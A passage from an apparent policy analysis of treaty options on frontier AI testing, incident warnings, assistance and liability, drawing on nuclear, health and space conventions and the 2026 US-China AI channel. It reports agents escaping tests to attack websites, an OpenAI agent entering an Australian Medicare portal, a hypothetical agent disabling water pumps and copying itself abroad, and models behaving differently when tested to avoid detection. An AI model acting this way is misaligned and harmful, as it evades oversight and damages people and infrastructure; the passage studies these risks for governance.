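METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on secret information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The Commission's access rules would avoid much of this problem, since its experts could report to the Commission without the company's approval.

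Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not show how they will behave in use. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to rule that out, which they don't get in an ordinary test before release.

These objections are stronger against a treaty that halts training automatically at a given score than against one in which a panel weighs several kinds of evidence, although a panel takes longer and gives Northland more to dispute.

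### Tests that cause harm

A duty to test could itself endanger other countries. Several of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 began in tests, including the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico reported that Virkkunen has mentioned cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, in which agents attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States. She also told ECO that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

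Testers have to let a model try dangerous things to find out whether it can do them. A treaty that requires more tests should therefore also say how developers must isolate the model, and who pays if it escapes. Otherwise Southland could suffer damage from a test it had asked Northland to carry out. As the Commission official reads the AI Act, the EU would step in only once a model had escaped, which is too late to check whether the test was safe.

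### A duty without a pass mark

States can promise each other safety tests without agreeing on what counts as safe. They could bind themselves to test every frontier model and report the results, leaving each government to decide how to respond. A judge could then rule on simple questions, such as whether a state ran the test and reported on time.

International law already contains duties of this kind. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a state must assess whether a large project, such as a power station, would harm its neighbours' environment, and must consult them before deciding whether to approve it. The state must take their comments into account but can still go ahead. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and notify before authorising pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The court did not find that the mill that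 was built had polluted the river unlawfully, and the mill kept running.

The case shows that a court can enforce a duty to inform even when there is no standard that the results must meet, but the state owed the information may gain little from winning. Argentina received only a ruling that it was right about the procedure. The large study of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect from transparency rules, which is another reason for caution.

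Northland could also comply with such a duty without testing properly. If it gave its testers two days and no help from the company, they would probably find nothing alarming, and Northland could truthfully report that. The treaty would need minimum standards for time, access and effort, and the network's guidance could help set them. To deal with cheating, the treaty could require testers to publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did. Southland could then draw its own conclusions from all three figures: 11.3, 71 and more than 270.

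Some test results are dangerous to share. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive details about weapons, cyberattacks and ways around a model's safeguards. Northland could tell Southland that a model had reached a dangerous level of biological skill without handing over the test questions and answers. Southland would have to trust Northland's report, unless an institute that both states trusted could repeat the test.

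Even an honest report might make matters worse. If Southland learned that Northland's model was well ahead of its own, it might race harder. But without a report, Southland might assume it was far behind and race anyway. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much each government already knows from its spies.

A duty to test and report is still much more realistic for the United States and China than a duty to stop, because it leaves both free to release their models and they already plan to compare methods. In the 2030 case, Southland would learn that Northland's model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Southland could then strengthen its defences, warn other countries or refuse to buy the model, but it could not make Northland stop.

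## Whether states can owe each other warning and help after an incident

A duty to warn would restrict Northland even less than a duty to test and report. Its companies could keep training, and it would owe Southland nothing until one of its AI systems caused trouble there. Suppose that in 2030 an AI agent escapes from a test at Northland's leading company and starts switching off pumps in Southland's water supply. If Northland warns Southland at once, Southland's engineers can disconnect the pumps. Northland benefits too, because Southland might otherwise mistake the intrusion for an attack and retaliate. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily misread AI cyber incidents as deliberate escalation.

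How much a call reassures Southland depends on whether an attacker would make one too. Suppose Southland initially thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It expects Northland to call after 90% of accidents, and to claim after 30% of attacks that they were accidents. (These numbers are invented.) If Northland calls, the probability of an accident rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If Northland doesn't call, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. A channel that usually works therefore makes silence look more suspicious, but Northland will also be silent if its company hasn't noticed that the agent escaped.

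The two states need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to require a report, how soon to report it and whom to call. They also need domestic laws that make companies report incidents to the government, because a government can only warn the other state about incidents it knows of.

### The treaties written after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only that evening. That summer, experts drafted two conventions in under four weeks, one on notification and one on assistance. States adopted both on 26 September. The notification convention took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. The United States and China have joined both.

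The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers releases of radioactive material that cross or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" (Article 1). The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected (Article 2). It must report details including the cause, the likely course of the accident and the weather (Article 5). Each party must also name a contact point (Article 7). The convention sets no deadline in hours. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons (Article 3).

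Japan reported the Fukushima Daiichi accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency on 11 March 2011, the day a tsunami hit the plant, and kept sending updates. But in April the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had warned it.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked governments about it, and none reported an accident. France's radiation safety institute traced the release to the area between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. The institute considered the amounts that reached Europe harmless, so the responsible state could argue that it never owed anyone a warning. An AI treaty that covered only serious harm abroad would have the same weakness, because the state that caused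 an incident would be the first to judge how serious it was.

### The 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations are more precise. When a state hears of an urgent outbreak, Annex 1 gives it 48 hours to assess the reports. Annex 2 lists four criteria: the event is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the event meets at least two, Article 6 requires the state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the assessment. States must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. Article 4 requires each state to keep an office that the organisation can reach at any time.

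An AI treaty could copy this test. The questions might be whether a system acted without authorisation, whether it affected another country, whether it is still running and whether it threatens an essential service. If two yes answers were again enough, a state would have to report an agent that broke into a foreign database, even if the agent did no damage.

The United States followed the rule in April 2009. Its laboratories identified a second case of a new swine influenza on 17 April, and it notified the World Health Organization the next day.

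When a state does not report an outbreak, Article 10 of the International Health Regulations lets the World Health Organization (WHO) ask the government about it based on information from other sources. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan after learning of it from a notice on the city health commission's website. Chinese officials provided information on 3 January.

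A government that reports promptly may also suffer for it. South Africa told the World Health Organization about the omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. If a country reported an AI incident, customers could similarly abandon its companies. Parties could promise not to restrict a product solely because its developer reported an incident, but they would want an exception for products that are still dangerous.

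### The US-China channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without one.

The United States and China agreed on the incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

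The main difference is that the American text covers "super intelligence" and the Chinese text covers AI. China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The difference hardly matters today, since Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI. But in a later dispute, an American official could argue that an ordinary agent isn't superintelligent, so its escape needn't be reported.

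Neither text obliges a government to use the channel. Stan pointed out that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) found in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kinds of notifications the two sides would give each other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has also mentioned future talks on how to respond to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

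China and the United States held the first session of the dialogue during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge, China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents quickly but did not say whether it was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

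When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* noted that the Chinese account contained no binding agreement on AI. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported that no details were available about their content or when negotiations would start. The unwritten understanding on military decisions, also from Shenzhen, does not cover incident warnings.

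The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, neither government is known to have announced a result.

Experts have suggested several thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more alerts than Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wanted news of any incident involving nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

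Unofficial talks may help with the definitions. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* reports that Chinese and American experts used specific scenarios to discuss tiers of risk and what each side means by "loss of control".

### Unanswered calls

The two countries already have other crisis lines, and Chinese officials have sometimes refused to use them. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan, the US ambassador tried for hours to reach someone in authority, although the two presidents had been linked by a direct telephone line since 1998. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined and later said the United States had not created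 the right atmosphere for a call.

China also suspended the two militaries' regular meetings on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed about twenty months later, in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Relations have since improved. The militaries' working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in early November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

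These cases are a little less discouraging for AI warnings than they look, because in both the United States wanted something from China. In 2001 it wanted its crew back, and in 2023 it wanted a conversation that China had political reasons to refuse. Southland, by contrast, can benefit from a warning about its water pumps without replying. The US-Soviet hotline of 1963 carried written messages, so nobody had to answer a call. During the Six-Day War in 1967, the United States used it to tell the Soviet Union that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged ship, the USS *Liberty*, so that the Soviets would not mistake their purpose.

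An AI channel could similarly send written alerts, with an automatic receipt, to technical staff on duty around the clock. The parties could also agree never to suspend the channel in protest. The AI dialogue is part of the same arrangement as the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could disrupt it. China's latest suspension of an additional tariff on American goods lasts only two months from 10 November 2026.

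### 84 days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent entered a government portal in Australia and reached non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The company learned of the intrusion in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

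A rule giving OpenAI 24 hours after discovery would have helped less than one might expect. The table shows the result for the earliest and latest possible dates in August.

| | If OpenAI found out on 1 August | If OpenAI found out on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before discovery | 44 days | 74 days |
| Delay between discovery and warning | 40 days | 10 days |
| Total delay under a 24-hour rule | 45 days | 75 days |
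| Time saved | 39 days | 9 days |

More than half of the delay, and perhaps nearly nine tenths of it, came before the company knew about the incident. Existing laws have the same gap, because a company can't report an incident until it knows about it. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires one "without undue delay", and China requires most network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours.

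To shorten the first part, states would have to make developers look for incidents. Suppose a company had to review the activity of every agent with internet access within seven days and report any intrusion a day later. If the review had caught the agent, Australia would have known by 26 June, after eight days. Such reviews would produce false alarms. An automated check that wrongly flagged one session in 10,000 would flag 1,000 of the 10 million sessions a large company might run in a week. Developers could begin with training and tests, where several of the 2026 incidents started and there are fewer sessions to check.

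The Australian case also shows how much a duty to report depends on the threshold. The United States would have had to report the intrusion under Triolo's standard, if that standard applied to Australia, but probably not under Chan's, because nobody has found serious harm. The US-China channel would not have covered Australia. The signatories of the Paris Call promised in November to strengthen early warning, but Australia was not among the first to sign and the United States did not sign.

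Sending every warning through Washington would add another delay while officials decided whether to pass it on. A treaty could instead require each state to make its companies warn the affected government directly and send a copy to their own. Companies would need to know whom to contact abroad, so each state would have to publish a contact point.

### Who has to help?

Under Article 2 of the 1986 nuclear assistance convention, a state can ask any other party for help. The other party must promptly decide whether it can help and say on what terms, but it may refuse. Article 3 leaves the requesting state in charge of any assistance on its own territory.

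Chile used the convention in December 2005, after a worker at a building site in Nueva Aldea picked up a radioactive source that had fallen out of an inspection device. France treated his burns at a military hospital near Paris. Helping one patient took few resources and revealed no secrets, so the case doesn't show what a government would do for a rival during a large emergency.

An AI agreement could sensibly separate general help from help that only one party can give. Many countries could send engineers to repair Southland's water network, and states could leave this help voluntary, as the nuclear convention does. But if the agent is running on a company's servers in Northland, only someone in Northland can switch it off. States could make it a firm duty for Northland to stop the agent, cancel its passwords and preserve the record of what it did. If the agent had copied itself to computers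 in a third country, Northland would need that country's cooperation, so a treaty between two states would be too narrow.

Foreign help can also be unwelcome. Southland might not want Northland's engineers inside its water network, even after an honest accident. It could instead ask them to advise its own staff remotely.

### Who pays?

Under Article 7 of the assistance convention, a helper may help for free or ask for reimbursement, and must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities when choosing. Under Article 10, the requesting state can't normally sue a helper whose work goes wrong, although states may opt out of the rule when they join.

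These rules cover the cost of helping, but neither of the 1986 conventions gives a state harmed by an accident a right to compensation for the damage. The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing for the damage from Chernobyl.

The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects is stricter. A state that launches a satellite must pay for the damage it causes on the ground, even if the state took every precaution and a private company built the satellite. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million, but in 1981 it accepted C$3 million, only about a fifth of what it had spent.

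A similar rule for AI would spare Southland from having to prove that Northland's company had been careless. States would first have to agree which of them was liable, because one company might train an agent in the United States, run it in a Japanese data centre and sell its services to a customer in Brazil. For accidents during a developer's own tests, the developer's home state would be the obvious choice. That state could recover what it pays from the company or require the company to carry insurance.

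Liability can also discourage reporting, because admitting an incident helps victims sue the company. American aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. An AI treaty could reduce fines for companies that warn promptly, while leaving victims' claims intact. A company facing a large claim might still stay quiet if it thought nobody would trace the AI agent back to it.

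### What may a state keep secret?

The early notification convention lets a state provide information in confidence, and the assistance convention requires both sides to protect secrets they learn while working together. Neither convention lets a state omit the time and place of a reportable accident on the grounds that they are sensitive.

AI warnings could follow the same pattern. Northland would have to say when the incident began, which systems the agent entered, whether it is still running and how Southland can block it. Northland could keep the model's weights and the company's training methods secret, since Southland doesn't need them to protect its pumps. Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

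The hardest case is an unknown weakness in widely used software. Suppose the agent found one and used it to enter the water network. Southland needs the details to repair its systems, but it could also use them to attack everyone who hasn't repaired theirs, including companies in Northland. The two governments could give the software's maker a few days to prepare a repair before they share the details, while Southland disconnects the affected pumps. But if Northland's intelligence services were already using the same weakness to spy on Southland, they would probably oppose any warning.
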